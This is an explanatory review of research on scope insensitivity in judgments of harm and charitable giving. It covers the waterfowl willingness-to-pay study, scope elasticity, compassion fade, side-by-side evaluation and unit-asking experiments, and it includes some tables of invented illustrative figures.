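# Ways to make judgments about risk and harm respond to scale

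## What sensitivity to scale means and how it is measured

Scope insensitivity means that a judgment of value or concern changes little when the number of lives, or the size of the harm, changes a lot. For example, a person might give about as much to save ten strangers as to save ten thousand. Economists have argued about it since the 1980s, mostly over surveys used to put prices on wildlife and clean water, and psychologists have studied it in charitable giving and reactions to disasters. Researchers have also tested remedies, such as putting two options side by side or translating a large number into a familiar one, but whether a remedy works depends partly on how success is defined.

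The best-known example is a study of what people would pay to protect ducks and geese. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Exxon expected a damages claim based on contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that no market sells. The company hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports that the team surveyed adults in two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The team told them that migrating waterfowl drown in ponds of waste oil in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent this. Each person then wrote down the most their household would pay per year, through higher prices, for nets that would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Each person saw only one of these numbers.

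The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups.

### Putting a number on it

A common way to describe such results is a power function:

V = aN^b

Here V is the valuation, N is the number of lives (or birds), a is the value of saving one, and b is the scope elasticity, which is the percentage change in the valuation for a one per cent change in quantity. Given two quantities and their valuations, b is the logarithm of the ratio of the valuations divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the quantities. For the smallest and largest bird groups, that is ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605, or about 0.02. At that elasticity, doubling the number of birds raises the average payment by 1.4 per cent. If b were 1, people who pay $80 for 2,000 birds would pay $8,000 for 200,000.

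Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, use the same formula to sort views about how much human lives count. When b is 1, every life counts the same. When b is between 0 and 1, each further life still adds something, but less than the one before. When b is negative, the total response shrinks as the number of victims grows, so a thousand people in danger get a smaller response than one person does. They also allow for b above 1 when losses are large enough to threaten a whole group's survival, on the ground that each additional life then matters more.

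Economists don't agree on how low a scope elasticity can be before it is implausible. In *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) point out that standard consumer theory suggests values between 0 and 1, because people usually want the next unit of a good less than the last, and that well-behaved preferences can produce elasticities close to zero. Their own estimates, for renewable energy in Norway, ran from 0.13 to 0.58. Other economists have dismissed anything under 0.2 as implausible, but Dugstad and colleagues consider that cut-off arbitrary. An expert panel that advised the US government on willingness-to-pay surveys in the 1990s settled for rejecting results that were "implausibly unresponsive", and conceded that this was a judgment call.

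An elasticity of 0.02 looks bad by any of these tests, but the bird study has weaknesses. The economist Richard Carson made the main criticism in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), which notes that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. A respondent who went by the percentages read three versions of "very few". Carson also reanalysed the data without the highest and lowest tenth of the answers and found a statistically significant but small rise. His fitted line climbs from about $48 to about $65 across the range, an elasticity of roughly 0.07. David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The average answers imply an elasticity of about 0.08, or 0.11 without the two largest answers.

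So the exact figure is uncertain. Answers in the original study varied so widely that the true elasticity could plausibly be as high as 0.1, though not anywhere near 1. Exxon's interest in the outcome is also a fair reason for suspicion, although one of the researchers later wrote that the company had no influence on the design. Carson, a critic of the study, still thought it should probably count as evidence of insensitivity. But he disputed that such results are typical, pointing to more than thirty other tests that used separate groups of respondents.

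### Related effects with similar names

Several related terms are often confused. Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. According to *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), the psychiatrist Robert Lifton coined the phrase for the absence of emotional response to the mass deaths at Hiroshima. Compassion fade is a fall in sympathy or helping as the number of people in need rises. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) concluded that this decline can begin with the second endangered life. Some papers, including *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026), treat compassion fade and scope insensitivity as the same thing. But scope insensitivity is a flat response, with b near zero, while compassion fade means that b is negative. The distinction matters because a remedy strong enough to lift one person's response from flat to slightly rising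 might leave another's still falling.

The identified-victim effect is people's tendency to give more help to a specific, known victim than to unidentified or statistical ones. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) sets out four possible causes. The effect can occur when the number of victims is held fixed, so it isn't a form of scope insensitivity. But the two combine in the singularity effect, where one identified victim attracts more help than a group with the same need.

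Judgments can also depend on proportions. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people judged an intervention saving a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. In one experiment, as Dickert and colleagues recount it, saving 4,500 refugees seemed better in a camp of 11,000 (41 per cent of the camp) than in a camp of 250,000 (2 per cent).

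### What a remedy might change

A remedy for scope insensitivity could change whether people understand a number, whether they feel anything about it, how much they value what it stands for, or what they do. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) give a reason to doubt that these four change together in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*. They asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of twelve flood projects. On average the participants allotted £13,175 to save one British life and about £76,000 to save 10,812, or £7.04 per life. The total rose with the number of lives, at an elasticity of about 0.19. The spending limit lowered that figure only slightly, since the elasticity was only about 0.16 between one life and 32, where hardly anyone reached the limit.

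The same people also read short headlines about real people in mortal danger while in a brain scanner. The brain responses that tracked the number of British lives got weaker as that number rose, even though responses to possible money losses grew with the amount at stake. Brain activity is an imperfect measure of sympathy, and 25 people is a small sample. Still, the stated value of saving lives went up while at least one sign of emotional engagement went down, so a remedy that corrects either people's valuations or their feelings may not correct the other.

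Success can also be defined in several ways. The least demanding standard is that people value preventing a larger harm more than preventing a smaller one. Responses in the bird study don't meet even this standard between 2,000 and 20,000 birds, though the $2 drop could easily be due to chance. The strictest standard is that value rises in proportion to the size of the harm, which means b equals 1. Charities often care most about the total given, which can rise or fall regardless of how the elasticity changes. In the invented figures below, one group of donors receives an appeal for 10 people and a second group of equal size receives an appeal for 1,000.

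| | Average gift for 10 people | Average gift for 1,000 people | Elasticity | Larger harm ranked higher? | In proportion? | Combined gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $20.00 | $20.00 | 0 | No | No | $40.00 |
| Remedy A | $10.00 | $12.00 | 0.04 | Yes | No | $22.00 |
| Remedy B | $0.20 | $20.00 | 1 | Yes | Yes | $20.20 |
| Remedy C | $35.00 | $30.00 | −0.03 | No | No | $65.00 |

Remedy B produces perfectly proportional judgments but halves the money raised, because it works only by reducing gifts to the smaller cause. Remedy C leaves people slightly more generous to ten than to a thousand, but raises more than any other remedy. A fundraiser would choose C, while a health ministry deciding between programmes would have good reason to prefer B, since it needs to know which programme is worth more and by how much. Claims that a technique "overcomes" numbing are often based on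 just one of these columns.

### How the test is run

In a between-subjects design, each person sees one quantity and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person judges several quantities. The bird study is between-subjects and the flood task is within-subjects, which is one reason not to compare 0.02 with 0.19 too directly.

Between-subjects tests are harder to pass because each person sees only one quantity and has no other answer to be consistent with. People who judge several quantities can see what changes from one question to the next, and most will realise that a higher number calls for a higher answer. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, say that their own participants each judged only one target and so were probably unaware that, as a group, they were valuing fewer lives more highly.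 Kahneman had made a similar argument in the 1980s, when he claimed that economists had missed scope insensitivity because they varied the quantity within subjects.

A between-subjects test also needs a much larger sample for the same precision, because differences between people's incomes and habits add noise that drops out when the same person answers twice. A failure to find a significant difference may therefore mean only that the groups were small. But small groups can't explain the lack of a proportional response in a study like the one on birds, where the average would have had to rise a hundredfold.

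The right design depends on the decision being studied. People usually see a charity appeal on its own, as in a between-subjects test, while an official dividing a budget has several options to compare.

The people surveyed in the Atlanta malls didn't have to pay anything, and hypothetical answers tend to be too high. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, reports that many researchers believe people overstate their valuations by a factor of two or three. The gap is probably smaller for familiar purchases. The foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study cites experiments in which hypothetical offers for deer-hunting permits were too high by 25 per cent, 33 per cent and zero. Exaggerating by a constant factor doesn't affect measured sensitivity to scale, because if everyone doubles every answer, a doubles and b stays the same.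 But b does change if the exaggeration depends on the number, for instance if people promise large sums for large causes that they couldn't afford to pay.

Real donations have their own distortion, because experimenters usually hand out small amounts. Kogut and Ritov let students donate from the 20 shekels they had just earned, and almost nobody gave more than that. A student willing to give more than 2.50 shekels for one sick child could not have given eight times as much for eight children without adding money from their own wallet.

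### Why a consistent person might not give in proportion

Giving the same amount regardless of a disaster's scale can be reasonable. Budgets are limited, and a household that gives $100 after a flood can't give $10,000 after one a hundred times worse. Responsibility is also often shared. If the larger flood draws a hundred times as many donors, each can give the same $100 and the total will still match the need. The cost of saving each additional life may also fall, whereas the simple equal-value rule, as Dickert and colleagues note, assumes that it never does.

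People may also choose an amount without considering the number of birds. Desvousges and colleagues gave respondents a list of possible reasons for their answers, including what the household could afford and what it usually gave to environmental causes. Someone who reasons in either way will give the same figure for any number of birds, so the figure measures a budget or a habit rather than the value of a bird.

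These points justify much of the insensitivity to scale, but not all of it. A limited budget explains why nobody offered $8,000 to save 200,000 birds, but not why people offered $80 to save 2,000. A household that thought saving 200,000 birds was worth $88 could have kept the proportion by offering 88 cents for 2,000. None of these points justifies giving less as the number of lives rises while the cost per life stays the same.

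### Four diagnoses

Explanations of why large numbers fail to move people fall roughly into four groups, and each points towards different remedies.

One explanation for insensitivity to scale is that the number lacks a comparison. A figure such as 5,000 lives has low evaluability, meaning that a person who sees it alone can't easily tell whether it is high or low. A second explanation is that people don't understand the number, because they have no working sense of how a million differs from a billion or of how small a small probability is. A third is that the number evokes no feeling. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) adds that people who value by feeling respond to whether a harm is present and barely to its size, while people who calculate respond more steadily to size. The last is that a large number makes help seem futile through pseudoinefficacy, a reduced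 wish to help those who can be helped, caused by awareness of those who cannot.

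## The case for judging options side by side

If a number of lives carries little weight because people have nothing to compare it with, showing them a second number should fix the problem. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, argued for this idea in 1996 with an experiment on music dictionaries. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) recounts the experiment. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was in good condition, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries.

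Hsee explains the reversal by what people can judge from a single dictionary. They can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few know enough about music dictionaries to say whether 20,000 entries is a lot, so they base their price on the cover. When they see both dictionaries, they can tell that the intact one has only half as many entries. Most people buy a dictionary for its contents, so they now offer more for the torn one.

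On this account, people care about the number of entries in both conditions but can't use it without a comparison. This is an optimistic view when applied to lives, because it implies that people already care more about saving 5,000 than about saving 50, and only need help to see that 5,000 is large. A child's face, like a torn cover, has an effect without any comparison. The account therefore predicts that a single child whose face is shown will attract more help than a group when people see each appeal alone, and less when they see both.

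### One child against a group

Kogut and Ritov tested this with real money. In their first experiment, 153 students at the Hebrew University read about either one sick child or eight, and 62 of the students also saw names, ages and a photograph. The drug they needed would cost 1.5 million shekels in every version. With photographs, the average gift was 10.71 shekels for one child and 5.03 for eight, a scope elasticity of about −0.36. Without photographs, the average was 6.59 shekels for one child and 8.17 for eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

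The first pair of figures could simply reflect need, since eight families sharing a bill of 1.5 million shekels each need less help than one family facing it alone. So Kogut and Ritov asked another 67 students for hypothetical gifts, this time with the same cost per child. The students still offered more to the single child (38.62 shekels) than to the group (27.85).

Their second experiment, with 185 students, used one appeal for a single child and another for seven other children, all with photographs. The researchers cut the single child out of the group picture because choosing one child over a group that included that child would have looked absurd. Some students saw only one appeal, others saw both and could divide their money as they liked, and the rest saw both but could give to only one.

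| What the students saw | Average gift to one child | Average gift to seven children | Average total per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One appeal alone | 9.50 | 5.60 | 7.61 |
| Both, free to divide | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 |
| Both, only one allowed | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 |

The preference for the single child disappeared when students could divide their money between the two appeals, and 20 of the 37 who gave anything gave the same amount to both. The preference reversed only when students had to choose between the appeals. In that case, 43 of the 62 students picked the group, although about a third of all 62 then gave nothing.

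Students who had to choose between the two appeals gave as much on average as students who saw only one appeal or the other, and most of their money went to the seven children. But students who saw only the single child gave significantly more than students who saw both appeals gave in total, so a fundraiser who would otherwise have shown that child alone would have raised less by showing both.

### Lives saved against overheads

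Caviola and colleagues designed a closer match to the dictionaries, replacing the torn cover with a charity's overheads, the share of donations spent on administration. Charity A spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest, while Charity B spent $50 and saved two. Ninety-four Americans recruited online said how much they would hypothetically give. Those who saw only one charity offered $156 if it was A and $254 if it was B. Those who saw both offered $310 to A and $102 to B.

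A follow-up with 201 people includes a cleaner test, because two of its charities had the same 5 per cent overheads and differed only in whether they saved five lives or two. Seen alone, the charity that saved five got $284 and the one that saved two got $316, a gap small enough to be chance. Side by side, they got $358 and $60. The change of format had a very large effect, but the test favours side-by-side judgment, since participants would have needed a reason to ignore the only difference between the descriptions.

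Overheads still mattered when people compared charities side by side, though. The charity that saved five lives per $1,000 received a share of $358 when it spent 5 per cent on administration, but $241 when it spent 90 per cent. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people dislike overheads for their own sake, or take them as a sign of waste.

Side-by-side comparison worked less well in a version with environmental charities. People who saw both charities gave $240 to one that cut 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide and $181 to one that cut 200, but the difference wasn't significant. Perhaps people could see which charity cut more, but few knew whether the extra 300 tonnes mattered. If so, showing people a second number is sometimes not enough.

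Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the experiment on five lives and two in a preregistered study of 250 people in Britain. For charities that save people, the reversal appeared again. When people saw one charity at a time, the less effective one got £79 and the more effective one £65, but when they saw both, the less effective one got £35 and the more effective one £65. The evidence for the side-by-side difference is strong. The evidence for the difference between charities seen alone is weaker, because that difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. Charities that save animals showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

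### What else a comparison brings out

Comparing two options makes the number of lives easier to judge, but it also makes every other difference between them easier to judge. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) shows how much this matters in ten studies, in which 9,187 people judged hypothetical medical projects that cost the same. In each pair, one project had a feature that earlier research had linked to greater help, such as identified patients or patients from the participant's own country. Some participants rated one project from 0 to 100, some rated two side by side, and some had to choose between two.

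Erlandsson ran each test twice, once with equal numbers of patients and once with fewer patients in the favoured project. In the second version, the number of lives conflicts with another consideration. The results of that version appear below. He tested rescue proportion and identified victims in two similar studies each, and only one of each pair is included.

| Fewer patients or more patients | Ratings when seen alone | Ratings side by side | Chose the fewer |
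|---|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 4 in need, or 6 out of 100 | 73 and 44 | 80 and 63 | 46% |
| 1 relative, or 3 strangers | 70 and 63 | 71 and 76 | 70% |
| 4 Americans, or 6 Poles | 68 and 72 | 71 and 75 | 47% |
| 1 identified child, or 3 unidentified | 80 and 80 | 63 and 87 | 13% |
| 4 patients now, or 6 in a year | 69 and 70 | 80 and 71 | 80% |
| 4 children, or 6 adults | 65 and 67 | 74 and 76 | 60% |
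| 4 with healthy habits, or 6 who smoke, drink and overeat | 65 and 65 | 63 and 69 | 59% |
| 4 women, or 6 men | 67 and 71 | 66 and 73 | 31% |

Side-by-side comparison was most effective at countering the preference for identified patients. One child identified by name and face rated as highly as three unidentified children when people saw each project alone, but only 13 per cent chose the one child over the three. When there were three patients on each side, 73 per cent still chose the identified ones. The number of patients also mattered more than their gender. The preference for saving a high proportion persisted when people saw both options, with saving four out of four still rated above saving six out of a hundred. It disappeared only when people had to divide money between the options or choose one.

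Comparison worked against the larger group, however, when its treatment was delayed. People who saw one project rated it about the same whether it treated four patients now or six in a year. When people saw both projects, most preferred treating four now. A year's delay seems to be as hard to judge alone as two extra patients are, and when the comparison made both clear, the delay mattered more to most people.

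Erlandsson explains this pattern using Xilin Li and Hsee's distinction between evaluability and justifiability, which is whether people think an attribute should influence the decision. The number of patients is hard to evaluate but easy to justify, while identification is easy to evaluate but hard to justify. A comparison therefore helps the larger group when the competing attribute is one people would be embarrassed to defend, but helps much less when they consider it a good reason, such as present need.

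Even when people see both options, their answers depend on how they are asked. People who saw both projects rated the one for three strangers slightly above the one for a single relative, but 70 per cent of those who had to choose picked the relative. When one project was for six women and the other for six men, participants rated them equally and split the money almost exactly in half, yet 78 per cent chose the women when they couldn't express indifference. These results make it hard to argue that side-by-side judgment simply reveals what people really value.

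The same data also contain some evidence against the idea that people neglect numbers because they have nothing to compare them with. People who saw only a project for three identified adults with COVID-19 rated it at 70, while people who saw only a project for one rated it at 56. For children with cancer, the ratings were 87 and 80. Kogut and Ritov found the opposite. These groups were several times as large as theirs, but they rated imaginary projects, whereas Kogut and Ritov measured money. People may be able to judge numbers like one and three without a comparison. If so, the lack of a comparison should matter most for numbers like 5,000, which few of these experiments used.

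### A ranking or a proportion

Most of this evidence concerns whether people rank the larger group higher, which is the least demanding standard. The best sign that comparison also makes people respond in proportion to the numbers comes from an experiment by Hsee and colleagues that Erlandsson cites. An appeal to save 200 polar bears attracted no more money than an appeal to save 100 when each was seen alone, but almost twice as much when they were seen side by side. The elasticity therefore rose from about 0 to just under 1. But a single doubling is about the easiest case possible, because anyone can see that 200 is twice 100 and give twice as much.

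Judging options side by side helps less when they span a wide range. In the flood task described earlier, people compared twelve projects of widely different sizes, but the elasticity was still only about 0.19. When people compare two numbers, they can tell which is larger, and they may also see the ratio if the numbers are small and round, but they don't get any sense of one disaster being ten thousand times worse than another.

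Experiments in which people divide a fixed sum can't settle the matter, because how people divide money reflects their wish to be fair, or to leave nobody out, as well as the value they put on each outcome. Caviola's participants gave three times as much to the charity that saved five lives as to the one that saved two, which is close to the 2.5 ratio of lives saved. But someone who counts every life equally and wants to save as many as possible should give all the money to the charity that saves five, rather than split it five to two.

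That wish to be fair complicates the claim that comparing appeals increases help for larger groups. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, reports that Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021) found in several experiments that people who saw multiple requests gave more to larger groups. Their paper is titled *Victim number effects in charitable giving: Joint evaluations promote egalitarian decisions*. "Egalitarian" here could mean treating each victim equally, so that seven children get seven times as much as one, or treating each appeal equally, so that both get the same amount and each of the seven gets a seventh of what the single child gets. Most donors in Kogut and Ritov's free-division condition gave both appeals the same amount.

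Giving more to larger groups is an improvement, but the increase may be only slight. The experimental results are also mixed. According to Meier, one side-by-side experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues still found compassion fade.

### When people see the figures and choose something else

If evaluability is the explanation, neglecting numbers is a kind of mistake, and people who can easily compare charities' results will choose the best one. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) gave 401 people a list of 18 options, each with an effectiveness score between 70 and 100, and asked them to imagine placing $250. Half were told the options were charities and half were told they were investments. The names and scores were otherwise alike.

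Among people choosing an investment, 50.3 per cent took the highest-scoring option, compared with 32.2 per cent of those choosing a charity. Random picking would have produced about 6 per cent, so the scores clearly influenced people's choices. But even with only three options, when comparison should be easiest, 46 per cent chose the top charity, compared with the third expected by chance.

Doubts about the scores don't explain the gap, since participants thought objective ratings were more possible for charities than for investments. But they considered charity a matter of personal taste. In a separate survey, 126 people rated choosing a charity about as subjective as choosing a restaurant, and much more subjective than choosing a medical treatment.

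Another of these studies supports the same point without using scores. Participants read about Mary, who could pay for either a month of food for five African children or two hours of job training for one homeless person in her town. When they read that Mary felt attached to local causes, they tended to say she should pay for the training, even though on average they judged that the food charity did more good.

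These scores aren't numbers of lives, and a gap between 85 and 95 may not seem big enough to justify giving up a favourite cause. When Berman and colleagues widened the range to run from 0 to 100, more people chose the top option, although they still did so less often for charities than for investments. People also followed the figures more closely when the charities served similar causes. Caviola's charities had no stated cause, so people had little reason to prefer one personally. Some preferences are also moral. Paolacci and Yalcin (2020), in *Fewer but poorer*, found that many people choose to help disadvantaged people even when they could save a larger number of people who are better off.

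Responsibility affects how much people use side-by-side scores. Berman and colleagues asked 419 people in Britain to fund one of three research departments, with scores of 92 for arthritis, 86 for heart disease and 74 for cancer. Some imagined being a private donor and others imagined running the medical centre. The odds of choosing a higher-scoring department were about twice as high for those who imagined running the centre. When no scores were shown, the role made no difference. Side-by-side figures may therefore be most useful to officials and grant-makers, who compare options as part of their job and don't see the money as theirs to spend on favourites.

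### When appeals arrive one at a time

Members of the public rarely see their options side by side. They usually respond to a single letter or a disaster on the news. Crowdfunding sites are an exception because they show visitors many appeals at once, and researchers have used them to test whether the laboratory results hold outside the lab.

*The Compassion Fade Effect* (Meier, 2025) analysed tens of thousands of projects on GoFundMe and counted the people in each project's main photograph. Each extra person was associated with about 1 per cent more donations and about $25 more in total, for projects that raised around $3,500 on average, and the benefit peaked at six people. Many experiments with single appeals found a decline instead. But the increase was small. Going from one person to six would add about $125, or less than 4 per cent, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.02, no higher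 than in the bird study.

The test is also imprecise, because the number of people in a photograph often differs from the number who will benefit, so donors have little reason to respond in proportion to it. Many donors follow a link from a friend and never see another project, and Meier could only estimate how many do this. Every project is on the same site, so there is no comparison group of matching appeals that people saw alone.

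In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, Habib, Hardisty and colleagues (2024) asked 300 people in Britain to divide a possible £100 lottery prize. One charity was £70 short of a £3,000 goal and the other was £2,700 short. When shown separately, the charities got £51 and £56 respectively. When shown side by side, they got £35 and £65. Lending data from the crowdfunding site Kiva showed a similar tilt towards projects far from their goals. This tilt is fairly sensible, since a charity that needs £70 can't use much more. But distance from a goal doesn't measure how many people will benefit, so a page that shows progress bars may draw attention to the wrong comparison.

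When an appeal arrives alone, donors could still compare it with earlier ones they remember. Garinther and colleagues found that larger groups got more even when people saw the requests one after another. But those requests all came within a single experiment, and a donor who gets one letter in March and another in June may not remember the first number.

A ratio can also make a figure easier to judge, because 100 per cent acts as a built-in reference point. Caviola and colleagues told some people that a charity would save "2 lives" and others that it would save "2 lives out of every 10 who are at risk". The ratio made the figure easier to judge, but it lowered the average hypothetical gift from $287 to $224. They didn't test whether a favourable ratio would raise gifts. Even if it did, it would draw attention to the proportion saved rather than the number, which is why saving four out of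 four can look better than saving six out of a hundred.

A fundraiser could also get donors to make the comparison themselves by asking what they would give to help one person before asking about the whole group.

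## The case for asking about one person first

Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) named this technique in *Unit Asking*. Fundraisers first ask donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one person in need, then how much they will actually give to help the whole group. In the best-known version, a kindergarten principal emails a request for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families, and donors think about one of those children before deciding how much to give for all 20.

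The technique is supposed to work in two steps. People who see only one number barely respond to it, so they name about as much for one child as other people name for 20. When they are then asked about all 20, repeating the first amount would imply that the other 19 don't matter, so they name a larger one. Hsee and colleagues describe such donors as "initially scope insensitive and subsequently scope consistent". Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) explain in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* that "consistent" means only that people give more for many than for one, not 20 times as much.

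The original results fit this account. Hsee's team asked 180 people to imagine donating to the kindergarten appeal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, people who answered only for the 20 children offered about $18, while people who answered for one child first offered about $49 for the 20. Another group answered only for one child and offered about $15, so the elasticity between one child and 20 was 0.06 when each group considered only one of those numbers. Unit asking nearly tripled the amount offered for the 20 children, but $49 is still far below the $300 they would get at $15 each.

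Hsee's team also ran two field tests with real money. In one, 320 employees of a Chinese company could give to 40 pupils in rural Sichuan. In the other, 101 wealthy business students could give anonymously to support the research of 70 doctoral students. Unit asking raised more in both. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in a replication also titled *Unit Asking*, put the increases at 65 per cent and 344 per cent, while the Association for Psychological Science gives about 90 per cent and over 500 per cent. Hsee and colleagues suspected that the business students responded more because they had more money to spare. That makes sense, since donors can only multiply a gift for one person if they can afford the total. But the two groups also gave to very different causes, and 101 people is a small sample.

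### Repeating the test

The behavioural scientist Joe Simmons repeated the kindergarten study within months and reported the results in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* (Simmons, 2013). The original effect was 0.88 standard deviations. In his first attempt, which used his own version of the appeal, it was 0.24 and not statistically significant. When he used the original materials and about 150 people per group, it was 0.48 and clearly significant.

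Simmons also noticed a possible weakness in unit asking. In his samples, people who answered only for one child did offer less than people who answered only for 20. If donors are already somewhat sensitive to numbers, their first answer will be low, and they may then stay close to it when they answer for the group. The method therefore relies partly on donors being insensitive to numbers, which is the problem it is meant to correct.

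Karlsson and colleagues tested whether the technique works for other causes. In February 2020 they asked 1,039 Americans to imagine one of three appeals: to buy presents for 20 kindergarten children, to care for 20 koalas rescued from a forest fire, or to contain fires in 20 forests. Across the three appeals, people offered an average of $8.25 when asked the plain question and $15.03 after unit asking. The effect didn't differ significantly between causes.

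They also checked how many people behaved as the theory predicts. Among those who answered both questions about children, 64 per cent offered more for 20 than for one, 34 per cent offered the same and 2 per cent offered less. For koalas, 58 per cent offered more and 40 per cent the same. For forest fires, only 41 per cent offered more, while 53 per cent offered the same. Some of these people presumably offered nothing both times, and others may have reached their limit with the first answer. But if a third to a half of donors offer the same amount both times, the technique can't be producing proportional judgments in most of them.

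The increase itself has replicated well. In three studies with between 984 and 1,632 people each, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll found that unit asking raised the average offer by a factor of about 1.9 in each study. Two of the studies used the kindergarten appeal and the third asked for help for 20 children with cancer. The donations were all hypothetical, so Hsee's two field tests are still the best evidence about real gifts.

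### Sympathy for one child

Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll tested another possible explanation, that thinking about one child arouses sympathy, which then spreads to the group. Unit asking would then just be a new form of the identified-victim effect. They varied how much people learned about an individual. Some saw a photograph of a small girl, some also read about her family's poverty, and in the cancer study some read a letter from parents whose daughter had died. Unit asking increased the amounts whether or not people had these details.

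The cancer study also compared people who rated their feelings before naming an amount with people who rated them afterwards. With the plain question, rating feelings first raised the average offer from $35 to $49. With unit asking, it made no significant difference ($82 and $75). Unit asking seems to work by getting people to compare amounts, rather than by making them feel more.

However, these studies can't easily show how unit asking combines with the identified-victim effect, because they didn't reproduce that effect. The photograph and the story didn't significantly raise donations in any of them, and the parents' letter lowered donations even though it made people more distressed. In *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, Moche and colleagues (2023) suggest reversing the questions as a better test. If unit asking works through consistency or proportional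 thinking, someone who offers $40 for 20 children should then offer $2 for one. If it works through sympathy for an individual, the reversed order should raise less money, because people would commit to an amount for the group before thinking about any one child.

### A larger gift or a response to numbers

Most of these experiments compare two ways of asking about the same number of people. They show that unit asking raises donations, but not whether donations depend on the size of the group. To test that, researchers have to vary the size. In the invented figures below, each row describes two sets of donors, one asked about a group of 10 and the other about a group of 100.

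| | Amount for one person | Amount for 10 | Amount for 100 | Elasticity from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Not asked | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| Unit asking, one-off increase | $20 | $40 | $40 | 0 |
| Unit asking, partial sensitivity | $20 | $40 | $80 | 0.30 |
| Unit asking, full sensitivity | $20 | $200 | $2,000 | 1 |

In the second row, each donor gives twice as much for the group as for one person, which looks like sensitivity to numbers, but the group of 100 gets no more than the group of 10. These donors add something because the group is more than one person, without considering how many more. A researcher who tested only groups of 10 would get the same results from the second row as from the third.

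Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, varied group size in four donation studies with 2,045 people in total. Their results resemble the second row. Unit asking led to a one-time increase in the amounts people offered, but they found no evidence that people then offered more for larger groups.

They also tried a longer version, sequential unit asking, which asks about increasing numbers of people until it reaches the whole group. A donor might answer for one person, then 10, then 50, then 100. Each step gives donors another chance to notice that the number has grown and raise the amount. If they raised it at every step, and larger groups took more steps, larger groups would end up with more. The longer version raised more money than the two-question version in three of the four studies, but it didn't make people respond to the size of the group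 either.

These results also suggest that people neglect numbers even when they have a good basis for comparison. After deciding how much they would give to help one child, donors still seem to offer about the same for a large group as for a small one.

Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll reached a different conclusion from a study of 1,979 people, in which the kindergarten had either 20 children or 200. With the plain question, the average offer was $39 for 20 children and $75 for 200 (an elasticity of about 0.28), a difference that could be due to chance. With unit asking, it was $63 and $204 (about 0.51). Moche and colleagues add that Hsee's team briefly mentioned an unpublished experiment with groups of 10 and 100 that had a similar result.

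A few very large hypothetical offers must have raised the $204 average, though. The standard deviation in that group was $931, even after the researchers removed the most extreme answers. A single offer of $10,000 among 500 people adds $20 to the average. Maier and colleagues used statistical models designed for such skewed answers.

In the same study, some participants answered first for five children instead of one, and they then offered more for the whole group of 20 ($174 against $93). Multiplying up from a unit should have produced the opposite result, because under the theory people name about the same amount for five children as for one, and 20 is only four times five. The answers varied widely, so this comparison is uncertain too, but it suggests that people weren't doing much arithmetic. The increase in giving is well established, but the evidence that it grows with the size of the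 group is weak.

### Giving money and valuing an outcome

Maier and colleagues got a different result when they changed the kind of question. In a fifth study, 537 people answered contingent valuation questions, the type used in the bird study, instead of saying what they would donate. The amounts rose with the size of the group with every asking technique, so unit asking can't explain the increase.

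Donation questions and contingent valuation questions differ in what the money buys. In a donation question, people state how much they would contribute to a cause. A $20 contribution buys the same number of presents whether the fund serves 10 children or 100, so a donor who wants to provide $20 worth of presents has no reason to give more to the larger fund. In a contingent valuation question, people typically state the most they would pay for the whole outcome, such as presents for all 100 children instead of none. The same payment then helps more children when the group is larger, so giving the same answer for 10 and for 100 is much harder to justify.

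Some of the donation studies in which giving barely changed with the number helped may therefore show reasonable giving rather than neglect of numbers. But changing the question doesn't reliably make answers respond to scale, because answers in the bird study also barely changed with the number of birds.

### Costs and harms per person

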